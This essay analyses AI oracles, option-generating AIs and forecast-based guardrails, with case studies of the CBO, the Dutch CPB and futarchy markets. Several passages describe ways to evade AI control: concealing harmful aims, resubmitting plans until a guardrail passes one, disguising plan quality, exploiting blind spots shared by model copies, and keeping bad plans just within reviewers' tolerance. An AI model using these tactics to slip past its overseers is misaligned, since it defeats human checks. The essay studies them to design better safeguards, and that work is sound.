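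A related objection is that a model may contain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a network conceals a harmful aim, either the aim shows up in the intermediate statements that the Explainer proposes, where auditors can read it, or the network gives false forecasts about harm, which the loss penalises. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, but argue that their bound doesn't need a full solution, because it counts harmful forecasts whatever the network represents internally. If so, unreported knowledge matters mainly because it could make R or C larger than anyone expects.

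Biased data are a more basic problem, because the Predictor could reproduce the ideal forecasts and still mislead people. Someone might choose the records so that honest reasoning from them favours a particular result. The design partly defends against this by recording most sources as claims. If a construction firm writes that sea walls never fail, the data record only that the firm wrote it, and the Predictor has to judge whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues think it would be hard to select data that steer the forecasts despite this defence, and that such a selection is very unlikely to occur by accident, but they do not analyse deliberate attacks of this kind.

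Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment because the data may support several of them equally well. In their 2025 outline, Bengio and colleagues suggested having the AI forecast a world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. The 2026 design instead has the Predictor forecast what would happen if the system released a given number, and looks for numbers that would remain accurate once released. If there are several, ordinary program code picks one using a human-written rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For the wetlands, that rule could choose 20 per cent over 95. The choice still affects whether people leave their homes, but the council can read and dispute the rule.

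### Steering without a motive

An oracle that only reports its estimates can still make one self-fulfilling forecast rather than another. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, an 80 per cent forecast and a 30 per cent forecast for the same event would both come true. An oracle that maximised its score would report 80, because that scores 0.84 instead of 0.79. An oracle that only reports its estimates has no preference between the two, but it must report something, and the result may depend on a trivial detail, such as which number its calculation reaches first. If the same detail decides the forecast in a thousand cities, it will push them all the same way.

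Gaps in the data can have a similar effect. Suppose engineers have published many studies of walls that worked and few of walls that failed, while records of restored marshes are short and incomplete. An oracle trained on this data could be too optimistic about walls everywhere. Unlike an oracle with a motive, it wouldn't behave differently when people were checking, so auditors could measure the error and correct for it if cities had tried both options.

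If they haven't, the untested option becomes a problem again. Suppose the oracle sincerely gives A a 5 per cent chance of success because its data are poor, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Every council takes B, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time, as forecast, so no new data about A ever arrive. Retraining on the latest records doesn't help, because they are all about B.

A little random choice would help here too. If 5 out of 100 cities agreed to try A, the real chance of at least two successes would be 81 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if the oracle's forecast were right. By the oracle's figures, trying A would lower each of the five cities' chance of success by only five percentage points.

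## What happens in institutions that score proposals they did not write?

Some institutions already separate forecasting from writing options. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills in the United States Congress would cost. The CPB, the Dutch government's independent economic bureau, estimates the effects of party manifestos before elections. A few groups that manage cryptocurrency funds use betting markets to forecast the effects of their members' proposals. The people who write proposals for these evaluators soon learn what gets a good forecast.

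### How a bill gets its score

CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) reports that the agency produces hundreds of cost estimates and answers thousands of requests for technical assistance each year. The agency makes no policy recommendations.

To get an estimate, a committee or a member of Congress sends a bill or a draft to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Analysts work out what the federal government would spend and collect if it passed, and compare this with a baseline projection under current law. The difference over the next ten years is the bill's score. Much of the work is predicting how people and institutions would respond to the new law. CBO's *10 things to know* explains that analysts combine computer model results with other evidence because the models often miss part of a bill's effects.

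CBO's scoring is close to the strict evaluation-only design, and it mainly estimates financial effects. Its estimates are advisory, but Congress can use them to enforce its own budget rules, and a score can then determine whether a bill passes.

Members of Congress therefore write bills to fit the ten-year window. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can pass some budget bills by a simple majority if they stay within an agreed limit and don't add to deficits after the window ends. In 2017 the limit for a tax bill was 1.5 trillion dollars. A tax cut of 200 billion dollars a year would break both conditions, because it would cost 2 trillion over ten years and continue afterwards. If it expired after seven years, it would cost 1.4 trillion and meet both conditions. The act Congress passed that year made its main cut for companies permanent but ended most of its cuts for individuals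 after 2025. Many supporters said at the time that they expected a later Congress to extend them.

CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* had to assume that the tax cuts would expire on schedule. This was part of the reason it projected that federal revenue would rise from 17.1 per cent of national income in 2025 to 18.2 per cent by 2027. When Congress extended most of the cuts in 2025, Senate Republicans left the forecast of what the government would collect unchanged but compared it with a baseline in which the cuts continued anyway, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. CBO estimated that, compared with current law, the bill would add 3.4 trillion dollars to deficits over ten years.

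Another way to improve a score is to collect money early and pay it out late. The 2010 health care law created a voluntary insurance programme for long-term care, called CLASS, in which people had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim. The period that CBO scored therefore included many premiums and few benefits, and CBO estimated that the programme would save about 70 billion dollars. CBO also warned that it would add to deficits in later decades, but the score did not cover those decades. The government abandoned CLASS in 2011 because it could not find a way to make the programme pay for itself.

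CBO also influences bills while members are still writing them. Besides producing 600 to 800 formal estimates a year, it gives informal feedback on drafts. In December 2009, senators were considering a rule that health insurers must spend at least 90 per cent of premiums on care. CBO announced that a rule that strict would make private insurance essentially a government programme, and that CBO would therefore count the premiums in the federal budget. The final law required 80 or 85 per cent, depending on the type of insurance. CBO had made no recommendation, but its accounting had made the 90 per cent rule much harder to pass than a looser one.

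### A list written by the evaluator

CBO sometimes writes options as well. Its *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024) describes 76 ways to cut spending or raise taxes. The House and Senate budget committees ask for these lists, according to CBO's *Options for Reducing the Deficit, 2023 to 2032*. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s 2024 Budget Options Report* (2024) found that most of the 76 were updated versions of long-standing proposals, with savings ranging from $6 billion to $3.4 trillion over ten years.

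Other people then choose from CBO's list of options. Concord Coalition's *Principles & Priorities* (2025), a group exercise in balancing the budget, takes most of its options and costs from CBO. *CBO's "Other Mandatory" Savings Options*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, adds another batch to a collection of savings that legislators can use to pay for new programmes. The Fox Business headline *The federal deficit keeps growing and the Congressional Budget Office has solutions* presents the neutral list as advice. When CBO used a table from an earlier edition in a presentation to illustrate how Congress might reduce deficits by $5 trillion, it had to add that the target wasn't a recommendation.

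The lists make some options easier to choose than others. A legislator who needs 50 billion dollars by Friday can take an option that already has an estimate, whereas a new idea has to wait for one. The lists contain only ways to reduce the deficit, so they leave out anything that costs money but might be worth it. If Congress stopped asking for the lists, it could avoid this influence, but its members would then have to think of more options themselves, and Gettys's experiments suggest they would do that badly.

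### Scoring a manifesto

The CPB has assessed Dutch election plans since 1986. Parties send it a list of measures, and its economists compare the measures' expected effects with a baseline of unchanged policy. *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* gives the first aim as making the parties' choices concrete and comparable, so CPB staff ask each party what its intentions mean in practice. A party that wants to "spend more on defence" has to give an amount and a date. The CPB seems to have little trouble sending vague options back to the parties, because it can ask questions and they want a result. Parties can also revise their measures after seeing provisional figures.

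Ten parties took part in the twelfth edition, CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025): GroenLinks-PvdA, VVD, NSC, D66, BBB, CDA, SGP, ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21. NSC and BBB took part for the first time. The results came out on 10 October 2025 (EY, 2025), 19 days before the election. KPMG Meijburg & Co (2025) warned that some parties had not had their plans assessed. These included Geert Wilders's PVV, which tied with D66 for the most seats. The PVV's absence evidently didn't lose it many supporters, though a sceptical voter might take a party's absence as a sign that its figures would look bad.

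The CPB assesses the measures that parties submit, which may differ from their published manifestos. Laka, which campaigns against nuclear power, compared the parties' submissions and manifestos on the issue in its *Inventarisatie van standpunten over kernenergie in de programma’s van politieke partijen* (2025). CDA, D66, Volt and ChristenUnie supported nuclear power in their manifestos but removed billions of euros for it from the packages they submitted. This is what one would expect if parties wrote one plan for voters and another for the economists, though they may have had other reasons, such as doubting that anyone could spend the money by 2030. Nobody seems to have measured how often parties adjust a measure to suit the CPB's models.

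It is easier to find signs that the published figures crowd out other subjects. The 2023 edition added an indicator for poverty. *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (Jaspers, 2025) describes a television appearance by Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, during the 2025 campaign. Timmermans attacked the VVD because its plans would push more than 150,000 people into poverty, while his own party's plans would lift 170,000 out of it. The full assessment ran to more than 300 pages, but figures like these are easy to use in an argument.

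Effects that the CPB doesn't calculate are harder to use. *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*, an opinion article on Wynia's Week, the website that published Jaspers, complains that the CPB assumes the same underlying economic growth for every party, so a plan that would speed up growth gets no credit for it. CPB (2023) also left out small measures, including only those worth more than 200 million euros, up from 100 million in 2021. A separate agency assesses environmental effects, but only five parties took part in its 2023 analysis, according to CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028*. When Overvest, Meijerink and Messelin reviewed an earlier round in *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*, the parties praised the CPB's expertise but said that the second analysis meant extra work. Some interviewees also found the long-term indicators of limited use.

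### Proposals that markets judge

In 2000, Robin Hanson extended his decision markets into a system of government called futarchy, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* People vote on a measure of success, anyone may propose policies, and the government adopts those that market prices indicate would help.

MetaDAO has run the best-known version since November 2023. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that jointly owns funds and makes decisions through software on a blockchain. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes how MetaDAO decides on a proposal. The software opens two markets in the group's token. Trades in the first count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price in the first market is higher than in the second by a set margin, such as 3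 per cent. Trading lasts three days by default.

Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* says that anyone can propose an idea for a small fee, but proposers must also provide the money that gets trading started, as Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* explains. MetaDAO had handled 62 decisions for nine DAOs, according to research by the investment firm Galaxy that Coinlive reposted in 2025. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. One proposal that passed let MetaDAO sell up to 2 million of its tokens, which raised $10 million. By October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* put the funds governed by such markets at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs.

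MetaDAO's markets measure only one outcome, the price of the token. They don't usefully forecast the effects of decisions too small to move that price, or benefits that traders can't sell.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that bad proposals can pass. If a proposal leaves out important details, sceptical traders may hesitate to bet against it in case those details are good. A vague proposal would then have an advantage over a clear one. The post concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals before trading starts, although the reviewers could then let their own bad proposals through. A reply calls the problem more theoretical than practical, because traders would value the group's token much less if they saw the group approve a proposal that took its money.

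One attempt at manipulation supports the reply. In Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?*, MetaDAO's founder recalls a man who proposed to buy $50,000 worth of tokens from the group and spent $250,000 trying to push up the price in the "pass" market. The proposal failed. But this is a single story from someone with an interest in it, and MetaDAO still has gatekeepers. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* discloses that a small group of key-holders can remove or cancel proposals. The company that directs them also works for MetaDAO, for up to $240,000 a month, under a budget that the markets approve.

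There seems to be no published study of whether the proposals that MetaDAO's markets approved turned out better than those they rejected. Such a study would be hard to do, since token prices rise and fall with the whole cryptocurrency market.

### Five grants and 22 projects

Optimism, which runs the Superchain family of blockchains, tested futarchy against a committee in 2025. Its growth team recommended 23 projects of a certain size, so outsiders could bet but couldn't add options. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 22 were in the final comparison. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism had 430 forecasters, who bet play money on how much each project would grow over 84 days if it received a grant of 100,000 OP tokens. Optimism measured growth by total value locked, the value of the cryptocurrency users have deposited. The five projects with the highest forecasts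 won grants. Optimism's usual grants council ranked the same projects and made five more grants.

| Project | Market's forecast of growth | Market's rank | Council's rank | Grant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 | market |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 | market |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 | market |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | below 10 | market |
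| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | below 10 | market |
| Silo | $41.2 million | 6 | 8 | council |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 | council |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 | council |
| Sushiswap | $37.7 million | 9 | below 10 | none |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 | council |

The market's top five grew by about 32.5 million dollars more than the council's top five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst. Both methods ranked Rocket Pool highly, but its measured total stayed at zero, apparently because people were confused about which deposits counted. The two lists differed by only three projects each, so the result is weak evidence for either method.

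The forecasts were far too high. Those for the five winners totalled 239 million dollars, but a commenter put their actual growth at about 31 million. Optimism suggested that play money was partly to blame, since nobody lost anything by exaggerating. If every forecast were exaggerated equally, the choice could still be sound, because only the order matters. But a small change in the forecasts could have changed the order. Before rounding, the forecasts for Polynomial and Silo differed by less than 0.1 per cent, and only Polynomial won a grant.

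The market also ranked projects by how much they would grow with a grant, whereas a grant-maker should consider how much growth the grant would add. Suppose one project would grow by 40 million dollars with a grant and 39 million without, while another would grow by 20 million with a grant and 5 million without. The market would fund the first, although the grant would add 15 times as much growth at the second. Something like this may have happened. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared the market's five winners with the other 17 projects and found an apparent effect of the grants, but the effect was not statistically significant after accounting for how fast each project had been growing beforehand.

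A critic in the forum thread *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* thought the experiment had measured the wrong thing. The critic said that most of the measured growth came from changes in cryptocurrency prices rather than new deposits, and that the council had marked Balancer & Beets down because it would use its tokens inefficiently. The critic was preparing the council's own budget, so was hardly neutral. But the market forecast only deposits, so forecasters had no way to express concerns about efficiency.

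### Testing forecasts for what nobody chose

Most bills that CBO scores never become law, so nobody finds out whether the scores were right. In 2017, for example, CBO forecast that a House bill to replace the 2010 health care law would leave 23 million more people without insurance by 2026. The bill failed. Congress later removed the old law's penalty for going uninsured, which tested one part of the plan. CBO had expected that change alone to leave 13 million more people uninsured by 2027, but soon lowered its estimate by about a third.

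Dutch parties govern in coalitions, so even a winning party almost never carries out its whole package. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that in futarchy, the market for a rejected policy closes. None of these institutions tries rejected options at random.

Optimism came closest to this by accident, when its council gave grants to five projects that the market had passed over. The forecasts for those projects assumed a grant, so they could also be compared with what happened, and they too were too high. The grants allowed the same check as a lottery without making anyone fund a project they thought was bad. Cities that share an oracle could get the same benefit if their councils have different values, because some would build walls where others restored wetlands, and the oracle's operators could check both kinds of forecast. This would work less well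 if the oracle made one option look terrible to every council.

### Evaluators that people can argue with

CBO's economists are no cleverer than the economists who criticise them. The agency consults outside experts with a variety of views, and anyone who dislikes an estimate can commission another. Politicians can also threaten the evaluator. In 2017 some House members tried to abolish the CBO division that produces most of its cost estimates, and the House voted them down. Dutch parties can refuse to take part, and Optimism's council could publicly dispute the results of an experiment that made it look bad. If an oracle were much better at forecasting than any person, its critics would struggle to tell a mistake from a surprising truth. We therefore can't learn much from these institutions about how well people would resist an oracle with a motive to steer them.

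They are better evidence of how people exploit a forecaster that has no such motive. Members of Congress took advantage of the ten-year scoring window, and a more accurate forecaster wouldn't have stopped them. CBO could have predicted every premium and claim under CLASS correctly, and the programme would still have looked like a saving over ten years. A better oracle would make the window easier to exploit, because it could score a thousand drafts in the time CBO takes to score one. For the flood defences, the council could ask for the same outcomes at 2050 and 2100, so that nobody can make an option look cheap by moving its costs to 2051.

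## What changes if a second AI writes the options?

Once an oracle can score a thousand drafts in the time people take to write one, somebody will want a second AI to write the drafts. People could then no longer be sure that a person had thought of every option. But this wouldn't necessarily bring back a single machine that plans and acts, because other people and programs could still forecast outcomes, choose a plan and carry it out.

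### Between a human menu and a planning machine

| Arrangement | Writes the options | Forecasts results | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-only oracle | people | oracle | people |
| AI prompts | people, after hints from an AI | oracle | people |
| Separate generator | an AI | oracle | people |
| Agent with a guardrail | an AI agent | predictor | the agent, unless the forecast blocks its action |
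| Single planning machine | the machine | the machine | the machine |

The smallest change is to have the second AI give people hints instead of writing options. It might ask the city's staff "Could you move whatever the water would damage?" and leave them to think of putting houses on stilts. General hints like this worked better than specific examples in Gettys's experiments. The staff still write and understand every option, though the AI influences which ones they think of. If the AI may only pick three hints from a list of 20 that people have written, it has 1,140 possible choices, or about 10 bits of influence.

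In 2023, Eric Drexler described a version with separate generators, which he called an open agency. People supply the goal in each prompt, and generative AI systems write many different plans in response. Separate critics help people compare the plans, most of which are discarded. Other AI systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors check the work and guide revisions.

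Drexler thinks this division of roles suits work that needs many skills over a long time, like building a factory or developing a drug. It suits driving a car less well, because one driver has to make decisions quickly. He also stresses that he is dividing roles rather than abilities, so a very capable model could fill any or all of the roles.

Suppose a second AI writes 200 flood plans and the oracle forecasts the results of each. The council's staff have time to read eight. They will probably read the eight with the best forecasts, so the oracle now helps decide which options people see. If people had written a short list of options instead, the council would have seen every option, however bad its forecasts were.

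### The guardrail's threshold test

An agent with a guardrail needs even less human attention. In LawZero's design, a scaffold of program code outside the Predictor handles goals, plans and actions. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Program code compares these figures with limits people have set, then allows the patch, requests more checks or blocks it.

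Bengio and colleagues define the test using log-odds. If an event has probability *p*, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail calculates

rise = log-odds of harm if the system acts − log-odds of harm if it takes the default,

and counts any fall as zero. It blocks the action if the rise is at least α, a limit that people choose. The paper's main definition covers releasing a forecast, where the default is to give no answer. For other actions, people have to specify a safe default.

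Suppose an agent runs the city's pumps and floodgates. The harm is a flood entering 500 or more homes this winter, and the default is to change nothing. With α = 0.69, the guardrail blocks any action that would multiply the odds of harm by about two or more.

| Chance of harm under the default | Chance of harm if the agent acts | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0 | allowed |
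| 1% | 1.5% | 0.41 | allowed |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | blocked |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 1.10 | blocked |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | allowed |

The last two rows show a weakness of measuring relative changes. The guardrail blocks an action that adds 2 chances in 100,000 but allows one that adds 10 in 100, because the risk in the second case is already 30 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis when doing nothing is risky, as it would be for a city with a storm on the way.

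Small permitted risks can also add up. If ten actions in a row each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5, compared with the situation the previous action left, all ten pass the test and the chance of harm rises from 1 to 37 per cent. One remedy is a budget for the whole series. If the ten actions equally share a total rise of 0.69 in log-odds, each may raise the odds by no more than about 7 per cent. The paper suggests such budgets but leaves the details to future work.

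An agent may also get to try again. Lu and Bengio list asking for a revised plan as one possible response to a risky proposal. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits a thousand dangerous versions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If a person takes over after three refusals, the chance is about 0.3 per cent.

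The guardrail blocks only the harms people have named, so the agent can still choose any option that avoids those harms. For example, a guardrail that checked only for flooding would let an agent protect homes by spending the city's entire budget.

### How AI-written ideas turn out

The most careful tests of how well AI generates ideas come from research on language models, where one person can try out an idea within a few months. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas by 49 researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Both worked on the same seven topics, and a language model put every idea into the same style. The 79 reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI, rated its ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly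 lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang then recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. The AI had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could adjust the experiments but not the central method. New reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

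| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The AI's ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference wasn't statistically significant. A funder who chose by the first scores would have favoured the AI's ideas and probably gained nothing.

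The optimizer's curse may explain part of the fall. The AI system wrote thousands of ideas and submitted those its ranking program put at the top, while each researcher submitted one. If the ranking program and the reviewers favored the same superficial qualities, the AI's top ideas would look better than they were. The AI may also have been worse at foreseeing practical problems.

The system also repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on each topic were distinct, even though its instructions listed the earlier titles and told it to avoid them. If the values of options are independent and normally distributed, the best of 4,000 is about 3.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 200 about 2.7. Repetition therefore lowers the value of the best option by almost one standard deviation, though the best of 200 is still far better than the best of ten, which is 1.54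 above average.

AI help can narrow people's ideas too. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some of them after seeing story ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but they were also more similar to one another. Flood plans differ from stories, but the same could happen if a hundred councils took hints from one AI. Each council might get a better list of options than its staff would have written alone, but all hundred might consider much the same defences and overlook the same alternatives.

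### How well AI can judge ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well an AI system could do the evaluator's job. They gave the system descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a program that searched earlier papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on 6,000 pairs of older ideas. It picked the better idea in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time.

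On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4 per cent), while a majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9 per cent). With so few pairs, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The experts got 27 right when only the best one on each topic was counted. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas from the execution study, some of them written by AI. It couldn't have seen the results of those ideas in training.

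More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained to compare ideas could transfer this skill to new fields and to Wen and colleagues' private test set. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to forecast how much each of 269 AI-written changes would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time without special training for the task. But its forecasts explained only 49 per cent of the variation in results on average, and all five models underestimated large changes. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess than when every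 option is meant to help.

Bansal and colleagues calculate that picking the idea this model rates highest achieves about 70 per cent of the gain from picking the true best. If the quality of options is normally distributed, a council would gain 1.08 standard deviations over the average option by picking this way from ten human options, and about 1.9 from 200 AI options. This comparison assumes that the two sets are equally good on average and equally easy to forecast.

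The second condition is doubtful, because the main reason to use a generator is to get unusual ideas, and those are probably harder to forecast. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 explained between 39 and 94 per cent of the variation, depending on the task. AI critics may also be biased. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

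### What a chooser can secure from a selfish proposer

So far the generator has had no stake in which option is chosen. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, studied the case where it does. A proposer examines *n* options and shows the chooser only one, which she can accept or reject in favor of keeping things as they are. The proposer's preferences may be completely different from hers. If she announces the right rule for what she will accept in advance, she can still expect at least half of what she would get by examining the same *n* options herself and taking the best.

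Her rule is to accept any proposal worth at least θ to her, where θ is a threshold that the best of the *n* options has an even chance of reaching. The proof adds two gains.

- There is a 1/2 chance that at least one option reaches θ. The proposer would rather have an acceptable option than nothing, so he proposes one, and she gets at least θ. On average this is worth θ/2.
- If an option is worth more than θ, there is at least a 1/2 chance that no other option reaches θ. The proposer then has nothing else to offer, so she gets the full excess. On average she therefore gets at least half of the best option's excess over θ.

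Together these come to

½ × θ + ½ × (average excess of the best option over θ) ≥ ½ × (average value of the best option).

If several options can have exactly the same value, she may have to demand more than θ instead of at least θ.

Suppose a contractor's AI examines ten flood plans and shows the city only one of them. Each plan's net benefit to the city is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million dollars. The table gives the city's average benefit in millions of dollars.

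| What the city accepts | Contractor's interests unrelated to the city's | Contractor's interests opposed to the city's |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan | 50 | 9 |
| Plans worth at least 72 | 83 | 77 |
| Plans worth at least 93.3 (the even-chance threshold) | 48 | 48 |
| The city examines all ten itself | 91 | 91 |

The even-chance threshold secures slightly more than half of 91. A threshold of 72 does much better here, but the city can only know this if it knows how the plans' values are distributed and has some idea of what the contractor wants. The even-chance threshold guarantees half for any distribution and any interests. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the guarantee rises to 63 per cent if the two sides' interests are unrelated, and to almost 75 per cent for long lists if the chooser can also see how much the proposer gains. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends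 similar guarantees to a large class of other delegated problems.

### If the proposer can disguise an option

The result assumes that the chooser knows how many options the proposer examines, and that those options are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that no option is worse for her than keeping things as they are, that she can adopt only an option the proposer has examined, and that she can see what an option is worth to her when he shows it to her.

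The last assumption fails if the contractor's AI can disguise how good a plan is. If it can make any plan look 30 million dollars better than it is, a plan worth 63.3 million passes a threshold of 93.3 million. The city could raise the threshold by 30 million if it knew the size of the exaggeration, but it probably wouldn't know.

The harm that real plans can do then matters too. When the city can see a plan's value, it rejects the harmful ones. If one accepted plan in a hundred leads to a disaster that the city couldn't see coming, costing 10 billion dollars, the average loss is 100 million dollars per accepted plan, as much as the best possible plan would bring in.

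Disguise also changes the effect of a longer search. Suppose the contractor's AI secretly examines a million plans instead of ten. If the city sees the plans' true values, the longer search helps it, because it almost always gets a plan worth at least 93.3 million. If the city sees only how good the plans look, the AI has many more chances to find a bad plan that looks excellent.

An oracle could help by forecasting what each proposed plan would do, and the city's guarantee would then depend on the quality of those forecasts. The proposer could undermine that guarantee without falsifying anything. Even if the oracle's forecasts are right on average, it will overrate some plans, and a proposer that can tell which ones can keep proposing them.

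### One model in both roles

A proposer is most likely to identify what the oracle overrates if both are copies of the same model. Even without a conflict of interest, copies may make the same mistakes. Suppose the proposer and the oracle each miss 10 per cent of the dangerous flaws in the proposer's plans. If their errors are independent, 1 per cent of flaws get past both. That rises to 5.5 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10 per cent if they have identical blind spots, in which case the second check adds nothing.

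Bansal and colleagues tested for one kind of shared error, whether models are too optimistic about their own ideas. Three of their five models had written the ideas. These models' forecasts for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models' forecasts for the same ideas, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests little favouritism, but the comparison couldn't reveal a mistake that all five models made. The models also had nothing to gain from getting their ideas accepted.

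Using models from different companies should help, but probably less than it seems, since companies train on much of the same text. Consequence-invariant training might remove an oracle's incentive to favour the generator, but it wouldn't correct a false belief both had learned from the same engineering reports. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument also covers only one Predictor, and they leave open whether its protections hold when several interact.

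### Options people can't assess

A generator may find good plans that people can't judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who compares each proposal with the current design. The chance of acceptance rises with the improvement in value and falls with the distance from the current design, because a more unfamiliar proposal takes more effort to evaluate. In one of their examples, the improvement equals the distance *d*, and the chance of acceptance is

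1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 0.5d²))).

The user accepts 62 per cent of proposals at a distance of 1 but only 2 per cent at a distance of 4, even though a proposal at that distance is a fourfold improvement. These figures come from assumptions and simulations, not measurements of real users, but a council could plausibly reject a good plan because nobody in the room can follow it.

The model also shows why a generator might make proposals it expects people to reject. A rejection can reveal how much unfamiliarity the user will tolerate. In the simulations, an assistant that planned for this did better when the main obstacle was that proposals were hard to evaluate. The same knowledge could help a generator with bad aims keep its plans just within what reviewers will accept.

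If the oracle's forecasts are good, the council could adopt a plan it doesn't understand, but it would then rely entirely on the oracle to catch a hidden fault. It could instead ask the generator to divide the plan into small changes that people can follow. Each change would then be easier to assess, but the sea wall also ended up 300 metres inland through a series of small changes.

### Drexler and Soares

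Drexler argues that dividing the roles makes imperfect alignment more tolerable. If a generator writes a bad plan, a critic may catch it. If the critics miss it, people may see the first small steps go wrong while they can still stop. Each system only has to do approximately what people intend, as in a company where nobody is perfectly reliable. The generator also has to write its plans down for other systems to carry out, so people and critics can inspect them.

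Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Drexler's earlier idea of dividing AI into separate services. He expected that either the division would leave out what makes intelligence powerful, making the separate systems too weak to matter, or one system would be intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. If a second AI writes the options, it would probably be that system, because inventing a plan that works in an unfamiliar situation requires much of the knowledge and foresight that make an agent dangerous.

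Drexler replies that his model doesn't depend on keeping any system weak. He has argued that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that people could easily set up, such as using many different systems and giving them no lasting memory of one another. A defender of a related design accepted that one component would need most of the intelligence, but proposed controlling it with programs that check each plan against a formal specification. That could work for the strength of a sea wall, but nobody has a formal specification of a good future for a city.

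Soares seems right that dividing the roles doesn't make the generator any safer, since its plans can still contain everything that makes machine-written plans dangerous. But Drexler is right that what happens to those plans matters, because a generator that can only submit text to independent critics has fewer ways to do harm than an agent that acts on its own plans. How much protection this gives depends on how well the critics can find faults that the generator hides.

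A generator no smarter than a good engineering firm might be enough for most flood plans, and other engineers could check its work. But to design a technology that no one knows how to build, the generator will have to understand things that its human reviewers don't. An AI critic able to check the plan may then need much the same understanding, and people would have to solve the alignment problem for the critic too.
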